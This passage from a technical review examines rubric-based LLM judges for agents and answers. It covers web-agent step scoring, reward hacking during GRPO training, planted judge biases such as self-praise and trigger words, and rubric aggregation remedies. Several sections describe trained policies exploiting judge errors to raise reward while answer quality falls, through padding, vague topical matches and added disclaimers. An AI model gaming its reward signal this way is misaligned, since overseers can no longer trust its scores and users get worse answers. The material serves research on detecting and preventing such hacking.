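Seeing the whole rubric helped in two cases and hurt in two. Only the two gains on the essays remained significant by the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The essays are also unusual because the judges graded them far more harshly than the human raters had. Luna and Gemini were somewhat less harsh when they saw the whole rubric, which by itself would bring their grades closer to the raters'. Across the other eight datasets, the average difference was about a point or less for each judge.

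Many individual verdicts changed. Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods on 24% of items, but repeating an identical whole-rubric request also changed 14% of them. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could also account for some of the difference.

The experiment compares accuracy and does not measure the halo effect itself. Measuring it would require checking whether a judge's verdicts on unrelated items rise and fall together more than the human ratings do, and whether separate requests reduce this. Any halo effect may be too weak to matter here, or separate requests may remove it while losing useful context. Separate requests also raised the number of requests almost fivefold and the cost by about 80% for Luna and Gemini. This experiment and the slightly higher self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found give little reason to expect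 that separate requests will make a judge more accurate or less biased in general.

### Scoring an agent's steps

A judge of an agent's steps often has to rate an action before its consequences are visible. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, built a judge for agents that use websites, where some mistakes, such as booking a non-refundable flight, can't be undone. Their judge, Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. At each step it reads the page and the proposed action, writes some feedback and answers "yes", "no" or "in progress" for each subgoal. The step's score is

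$$r(o, a) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big[ P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5 \, P_l(\text{in progress}) \Big]$$

where $o$ is the page, $a$ is the action, $L$ is the number of subgoals and $P_l$ is the probability that the judge gives to each answer for subgoal $l$.

Suppose a user wants a camera under a certain price, and the subgoals are to search for cameras, filter by price, open a suitable product and add it to the basket. The agent has searched and now sets the filter. If the judge is certain the search is done, gives the filter a 60% chance of "yes" and a 40% chance of "in progress" (which counts as half), and answers "no" to the rest, the score is $(1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.45$. If the agent had clicked on an advertisement instead, the score would have stayed at about 0.25. Kim and colleagues keep the subgoals broad, so that setting two filters in either order counts as the same progress. This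 makes the judge less likely to penalise an agent for taking an unexpected but valid route.

To test judges, they collected steps for which they had one good action and four bad ones. The judge scores all five. Its ranking score is the average of 1 divided by the good action's rank, multiplied by 100, so putting the good action first earns 100 and putting it second earns 50. A random order would average 45.7. A stricter measure counts the tasks on which the judge put the good action first at every step. These are the results on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, for judges that saw only text:

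| Judge | Measure | No checklist | Supplied checklist | Judge's own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ranking score | 34.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| | Whole task correct (%) | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | Ranking score | 59.2 | 69.7 | 55.4 |
| | Whole task correct (%) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Ranking score | 54.6 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
| | Whole task correct (%) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
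| Web-Shepherd (8B) | Ranking score | – | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| | Whole task correct (%) | – | 85.0 | 80.0 |

The supplied checklist raised GPT-4o-mini's ranking score from 34.4, which is worse than random, to 60.0. Some of the checklist's benefit may come from finer scores that break ties, rather than from better judgment. Without a checklist, the judge rated each action from 1 to 5, which tends to produce ties. In a related test, just adding the "in progress" option to GPT-4o-mini's checklist verdicts raised its average ranking score from 59.3 to 63.3.

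On WebArena, Qwen's text-only ranking score fell from 54.6 to 52.3 with the supplied checklist. But the test included only 69 WebArena steps, and Qwen put the good action first on just one fewer of them, so this is no evidence of harm. When Qwen also saw screenshots, the checklist raised its ranking score from 43.1 to 47.3. On the larger Mind2Web dataset, supplied checklists raised the text-only ranking scores of all three untrained judges by 4 to 19 points.

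Whole-task accuracy barely improved for the untrained judges. The WebArena figures appear to cover about 20 tasks, so GPT-4o-mini's rise from 5% to 15% would mean two more tasks. In the text-only results, Qwen either stayed the same or got worse, although Kim and colleagues write that checklists improved this measure for every baseline. Better step scores raise whole-task accuracy slowly because a judge must get every step of a task right. With the supplied checklist, GPT-4o put the good action first on 54% of steps. If its errors were independent, it would get all of a six-step task right only about 2% of the time. Web-Shepherd, at 96% of steps, would do so 77% of the time.

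The source of the checklist mattered as much as having one. GPT-4o did worse on WebArena with checklists it had written itself than with none, and on Mind2Web its own checklists changed its score by no more than about three points. GPT-4o-mini still gained from its own checklists, though less. Shen and colleagues also found that rubrics written from the prompt alone were harmful. A model that hasn't seen the website or a good solution may list subgoals that don't apply. Even Web-Shepherd sometimes listed a filter that the site did not have.

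Web-Shepherd's far higher scores come from both checklists and training on about 40,000 pairs of good and bad steps. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version without checklists, its scores dropped substantially, so the checklists helped. But the 3-billion-parameter version trained with them also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin when both used the same lists, so the training contributed a great deal too.

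Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, went further and scored each step on several dimensions. A model reads the task description and writes five dimensions, such as "API selection accuracy" or "error recovery", with descriptions of five levels for each. The judge rates every step from 1 to 5 on every dimension and estimates how relevant the step is to that dimension. Ding combined these ratings into one score for the whole attempt. On WebArena, these scores correlated with human ratings as follows.

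| Judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Generic fixed rubric | 0.51 |
| No rubric | 0.64 |
| Rubric template for the domain | 0.65 |
| Generic rubric, each step scored with written reasoning | 0.68 |
| Task-specific rubric, weighted average | 0.74 |
| Task-specific rubric, with minimum standards for each dimension | 0.79 |

The fourth row is the fairest baseline for the task-specific rubrics because it uses as many calls to the judge, and the rubrics beat it by 0.06 to 0.11. The generic rubric did worse than no rubric in one version and slightly better in another, so how the judge applies a list can matter as much as what is on it. The correlations are for whole attempts, so they do not show that the individual step ratings were correct. Errors on single steps can average out over an attempt.

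Ding's printed formula for the weighted average multiplies each rating by the step's relevance but does not divide by the total relevance. If only one of five equally weighted steps involves recovering from an error, and the agent does it perfectly, the agent gets 1 out of 5 for error recovery. If the experiments used the printed formula, it penalised agents on each dimension for every step irrelevant to that dimension.

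The best evidence on accuracy in judging single steps comes from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at research, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Following a written guide, they scored a step +1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Once an agent made an error, later steps that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected it. Two experts working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps.

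Twenty models then labelled the same steps under the same instructions. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps and located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of attempts. Qwen3-30B with reasoning, the best of the models Fan and colleagues class as open-source, reached 68.5% and 52.0%. Fan and colleagues did not test judges without the guide, so these results measure how well judges apply written criteria, not how much the criteria help.

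Even these figures can overstate a judge's accuracy, because most steps in some tasks are correct. In BFCL, the tool-use part of the benchmark, the published proportions imply that a judge could get about 77% by marking every step +1. Only two of the 20 models clearly scored higher. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail leaned towards +1 and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as progress. Whether a search or a question was useful often depends on what the agent does with the result, which a judge can't see in the step itself.

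## When rubric scores rise and quality falls: a mistaken judge or an incomplete rubric?

Tests on fixed outputs don't show how a judge's errors change once a policy starts training on the judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, tracked those errors while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They ran the training four times, on medical or scientific questions and with a weak or a strong judge, and kept the other settings the same. The policies wrote single answers, so the experiment is not direct evidence about agents' steps.

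The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Each checked the items in a question's rubric, and the reward was the weighted average, as in explicit aggregation. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics. Before training, the weak and strong judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

| Judge | Questions | Same verdict (%) | Wrongly credited (%) | Wrongly refused (%) |
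|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

### Counting newly earned credit

A rising training reward can reflect better answers, more judge errors or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited items, which the training judge marks as met at one check but did not mark as met 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

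$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in R_t} w_j}{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of items newly credited at check $t$ across all questions, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$.

The flight rubric illustrates the formula. Suppose the judge credits an agent at one check only with looking up the booking. At the next check, it also credits the agent with quoting the refund rule (weight 2), obtaining confirmation (1) and calling the cancel tool with a valid booking number (3). All three panel judges find that the agent only alluded to the rule. Two doubt that the customer's "fine" was a confirmation, and none disputes the booking number. Only the refund-rule item counts as wrongly credited, so the exploitation rate is $2/(2+1+3)$, or 33%.

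The rate would still be 33% if the agent had cancelled the wrong booking, because it measures only judge error, not gaps in the rubric.

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, and did not trend upward. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but a similar share of their new credit was false.

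The rise from 39% is better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level, because ordinary judging errors can produce a high starting level. By the panel's count, the untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available rubric credit. At that rate, a judge that wrongly credits one item in ten will get very roughly a third of its credits wrong.

But the rise alone isn't proof either, because the rate also goes up when genuine improvements run out. If false new credits stay at 10 per check while genuine ones fall from 15 to 5, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The reference scores help resolve this ambiguity. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

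The results were similar on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. By these scores it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished above its starting score on both measures, so the damage came from training too long against that judge.

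The reference panel is also little better than the strong judge at matching expert verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1 (100 is perfect). Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit under the strong judge, but some of those rejections may be panel errors or reasonable disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a rejection has to be unanimous. But the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts about as well as a single member's did, so unanimous rejections can be wrong too.

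### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 newly credited items. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted them into three kinds of error. They studied only written answers, so the examples of agent steps below are invented.

| Error | Share of cases (%) | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound item | 36.0 | The item requires the agent to state the refund and get a yes before cancelling. The agent gets a yes but never mentions the refund. |
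| The judge takes implied content as stated | 34.6 | The item requires the agent to say that seat fees are non-refundable. The agent writes "you may prefer to keep this booking", and the judge infers the warning. |
| The judge accepts a loose topical match | 29.4 | The item requires the agent to search the customer's account for duplicate bookings. The agent opens a help page about duplicate bookings. |

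Better instructions may not be enough to prevent these errors. The grading prompt already included an instruction to give no credit for a compound item unless the answer met every part of it. Splitting such items should help with the first kind of error, but the other two can occur even when an item has only one requirement. Grading each item in a separate request changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

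GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general limits of checking rubrics rather than one judge's blind spots. That may be right, but the classification method could have produced some of the similarity. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described each error in one sentence, with instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model then sorted the descriptions.

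### Which errors does a policy learn to exploit?

Some inaccurate judges train good policies. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges. When the open model Gemma 4 26B was the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored on average within one point of what it reached with the best judge. Grading with Gemma cost about 1% of what the reference judges would have cost. But training with a very weak judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below its starting score.

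The judges' agreement with the references did not reliably predict these results. On hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B's agreement was 0.76 out of 1, and the policy trained with it was one of the best. Qwen3-8B's agreement was about the same, but the policy trained with it did worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, and their reference judges all used the rubrics, so a policy that exploited gaps in those rubrics would still have looked successful.

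*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) draws on 58 studies, most of them about mathematics and programming. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study it cites, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

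Systematic errors can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a checker consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the error, learning slowed, stalled or collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these experiments, a checker that wrongly rewarded outputs containing a particular trigger word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

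A policy can exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes produces outputs that trigger the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with judges of mathematics answers. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each type of empty or evasive answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. Hacking occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Empty and evasive answers were naturally rare, so Lyu and colleagues had made them more common by adding them to the policy's earlier training data.

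Hacking occurred only on hard questions, which follows from how GRPO compares attempts. In a group of eight attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, an attempt that earns a 1 gets an $A$ of about 2.6 if it is the only one to do so, but about 0.6 if six attempts do. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has much more influence when honest attempts usually fail.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Natural judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer on its rubric and a second looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

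$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers can see both parts. If the sum rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the planted bias.

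Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with four planted preferences: particular words, a polite closing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They dated its onset to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. The choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

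| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in answers with a clean score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the rest. A value above 1 means good answers had the feature more often.

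Policies generally began hacking earlier when the feature the judge favored tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so it becomes common sooner. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, and the policies took more than 400 steps to exploit the judge's bias toward it. A developer who checks for hacking only early in a run could miss such a bias.

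With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive at best, and it depends on the period used to measure the odds ratio. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio was 1.01 for the fixed format and 0.78 for the particular words on HealthBench, which reverses their order even though hacking began 210 steps earlier with the words than with the format. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, which mattered greatly in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two settings without hacking, a polite tone in instruction following and a fixed format on HealthBench.

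How hard a feature was to produce affected how quickly it spread after onset. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the fixed format spread slowly. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. Hacking started earlier with a bigger bonus. For the particular words on HealthBench, onset moved from step 133 to step 70 as $\alpha$ increased from 0.3 to 1.0.

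The planted biases reduced or reversed the gains from training. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8% to 47.4%. The policy ended at 44.4% with a planted bias for particular words, 43.2% with one for tone and 36.1% with one for self-praise, the only score below the starting point. In instruction following, all three biased policies fell below their starting score. However, a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard, where a model compares general answers, would have missed the damage from self-praise, because that policy scored 10.5% there, against 10.3% before training.

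CHERRL simulates judge error in an unusually pure form, because it gives a large bonus almost every time the feature appears. It doesn't test for rubric gaps, because the clean judge uses the rubric too. To check the clean judge, two of the paper's authors scored answers from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without access to the clean score or the planted bias. Its best version missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six hacked runs, 82 of them from the slow-spreading format. The published comparison covers only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

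### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calling three leading models on every item at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. It measures how far the policy's usual answers are from the answers it writes when given the rubric.

At each check, the policy writes ten answers per question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in view and without it:

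$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell^{\text{without}}(o) - \ell^{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is one of the answers and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As training teaches the policy to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops moving towards zero, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires.

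The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 across all four runs. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training reward peaked at or near the final check, so under the weak judge it never gave a reason to stop training. In the three weak-judge medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training reward's peak.

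Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two ways the signal could mislead. Longer answers alone do not explain why the gap narrowed, because answers grew more under the weak judge, where the gap stalled. In the weak-judge medical run, the answers written with the rubric in view kept a panel score between 0.75 and 0.83, so they did not become easier to match by getting worse. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it. A large part of what the policy had to learn was therefore which points to include without being told.

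Like the exploitation rate, the self-internalization gap doesn't show whether the rubric describes a good answer. It measures only progress towards answers that fit the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the resulting medical answers did badly with judges without access to the rubric.

### Answers that satisfy the rubric and are worse

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a rubric gap by having the panel compare the trained and untrained models on 500 medical questions. To limit the effect of judge error, they used the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. A better judge can't resolve this conflict, because the same three models made both sets of judgments.

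The panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the answers changed.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This resembles the example of ten units of effort, with completeness as the listed quality. The judges had no question-specific rubric, but they did have criteria. Under their prompt, they had to rate the first five qualities before giving an overall score, and two of those, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. They were also instructed to score a response listing many items with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the policy had this fault, so the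 instruction probably strengthened the judges' preference for the untrained model. A reader who wanted a thorough answer might not have shared that preference.

The rating for factual correctness may have fallen mainly because the answers made more claims, and so more errors. The scale counts false claims, with three or four errors earning a 3 and one or two earning a 5. Over the training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose along with the total number of claims. But within each question, meeting more presence items had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.008). More false claims can still leave a patient worse off, but that is a different problem from a policy becoming less truthful.

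On HealthBench questions, the same trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. That could explain why judgments made with and without the rubric agreed more often, but not why the answers lost less quality. The policy had trained on the other rubrics whichever questions it was answering, and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. The questions are a more likely cause, since the policy's answers to them grew much less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

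The four training runs give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge therefore reduced the decline by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Judge error may have been the larger cause in both fields, though each percentage comes from a single pair of runs. The strong judge also made mistakes, so the rubric may not account for all of the remaining decline.

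### What the rubrics rewarded

A likely reason for the rubric gap is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 medical prompts. Items that checked whether something was present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that checked whether something was absent carried 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Almost half of the weight was on items that required a specific assertion, such as how blood volume changes in pregnancy, while 3.6% was on items that required the answer to have no errors.

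It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong, long-winded or beside the point. Rubrics can therefore end up with more presence items than absence items, which can reward padding. Suppose a rubric has nine presence items and one absence item, "contains no false statements", all with a weight of 1. The policy adds three claims to an answer that has no errors. Each claim has a 30% chance of satisfying a further presence item and a 10% chance of being false. The expected gain is 0.9 points, while the expected loss is 0.27, the chance that at least one claim is false. Once the answer contains one false statement, it has lost the absence item, and further errors don't lower the score.

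The policy's behaviour fits this account. During training, the share of presence items it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. The policy apparently learned to add warnings without making its advice safer. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to meet more presence items (a correlation of 0.53), but absence items had no such relationship with length.

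These correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and propose reweighting the items or adding targeted negative ones as the next experiments. They trained only once per setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The panel also consists of models, which may share errors with the training judges, and Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to mislead judges stronger than the one that trained it. A rival explanation is that the decline came from adding up the item scores, not from the choice of items.

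The judge's own bias toward long answers could also contribute. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with the same rubrics but different judges. Average answer length rose from 1,610 characters before training to between 3,016 and 4,742 after, depending on the judge, so the rubric alone did not determine length. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge led to the longest answers, much longer than with GPT-4o-mini. In the experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, however, answers grew less with GPT-OSS-120B than with GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments used different policies and different forms of scoring. In *Judging the Judges*, the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall rating.

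With a length penalty, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini wrote answers averaging 1,815 characters, down from 3,869. Its HealthBench score rose slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%, although the test favoured short answers because it cut off long ones. At least in that run, the policy could drop more than half of its text without scoring lower on the physicians' rubrics.

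## Does adding up the items cause the failure?

A weighted sum gives each item a fixed number of points, so a policy can miss the most important item and make up the points on easier ones. A medical answer that doesn't tell the patient to go to hospital might lose 10 points for the omission and regain them with reminders to rest and drink water. This compensation among items could lower quality even if the rubric lists the decisive item and the judge scores it correctly.

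Training can favor compensation, where points from easy items make up for missed hard ones, because items differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a patient needs to go to the hospital takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If both items earn the same number of points, the policy can raise its reward faster by adding the reminder.

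Some exams for people don't let success on other items make up for failing a critical one. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a training programme in Nigeria in which health workers had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80% of the non-critical steps.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether compensation explains the damage from rubric training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, using rubrics of about 30 items. Doubao-mini judged each item, and the reward was the weighted sum. The trained models wrote single answers and took no agent steps.

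A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave the policy's answers to HealthBench questions two scores. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric, the kind of list the policy had trained on. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

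Over three runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid wordy emergency referrals. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

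The measured loss in appropriateness depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, the fall was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna gave every model lower scores, but those scores also fell a lot, from 33.7 to 14.4. On answers that physicians had already labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians' labels nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

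### What the sum pays for

The researchers also looked for the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that no item asks for | +22.7 |
| Name something from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
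| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more listed item gains about 6 points. The researchers interpret this as compensation.

Compensation can't explain all of these numbers. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted items, each is worth about 3 points, so deleting the key recommendation should lower the score by at least that much if the judge had credited it. The loss of 0.9 suggests that the judge often hadn't credited it, or went on crediting it after the deletion. The gain of 22.7 is also odd, since a sum can rise only if the judge marks more items as met. Either the added material met some items after all or the judge was mistaken. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls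 one such mistake "Vacuous Credit", where a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific content an item requires. Some of the 7.3 points for naming an item may therefore come from judge error.

### Making items stand or fall together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's items into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. A group earns its combined weight only if every item in it holds.

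The model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group. Nursing examiners use a similar rule. In *The Storm Within*, a student who contaminated a sterile needle failed automatically, whatever their checklist score.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 items with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer treats the situation as non-urgent or omits advice not to eat or drink. An answer that correctly sends the patient to hospital could therefore lose all 59 points for leaving out the less important advice about eating and drinking.

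Grouping changes what each item is worth to the policy. Suppose a group has weight $W$ and the policy meets item $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other items. The expected reward from the group is $W$ times the product of all the probabilities, so the marginal reward for improving item $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\Big(W \prod_{j} p_j\Big) = W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the policy meets the three items in a group with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The marginal reward is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the group's weight for the hard item and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for either easy item. Raising the hard item's probability by 0.1 therefore adds 0.081 of the weight, while raising an easy item's by 0.1 adds 0.018. Under a sum with equal weights, either change would add 0.033.

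The incentive weakens when a group contains several hard items. If the policy meets three items with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, each hard item's marginal reward drops to 0.18. The policy meets all three only 3.6% of the time, so in about three-quarters of cases all eight attempts at a question would fail the group, and GRPO would get no training signal from it.

In the flight example, when the item "cancels the booking the customer wanted cancelled" was added to the sum, the wrong cancellation still scored higher than asking, whatever the item's weight. If an attempt must meet all five items to score 1, the right cancellation scores 1, while the wrong cancellation and the two attempts that ask score 0. GRPO would then no longer reinforce the wrong cancellation, but it would discourage asking as strongly as the wrong cancellation, because grouping items can't add credit for behavior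 that none of them describes.

### Which changes helped

The researchers retrained the policy three times under each of several other rewards. Two of these rewards kept the wording of every item. One grouped the items, and the other used implicit aggregation to produce one overall score.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
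| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness item | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
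| ProRubric plus one appropriateness item | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and using the overall score recovered 10.7. Both also gave slightly higher coverage than the weighted sum. Even the worst run with grouped items (31.9) scored higher than the best run with the weighted sum (28.4).

Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. However, those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Stronger evidence is that the policy trained on an overall score did much better than the one trained on the sum, with answers nearly as long (10,700 characters).

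Reweighting the items didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, and penalised needless tests. Because the scores were still added up, the policy could presumably make up for missing a critical item by satisfying more of the others.

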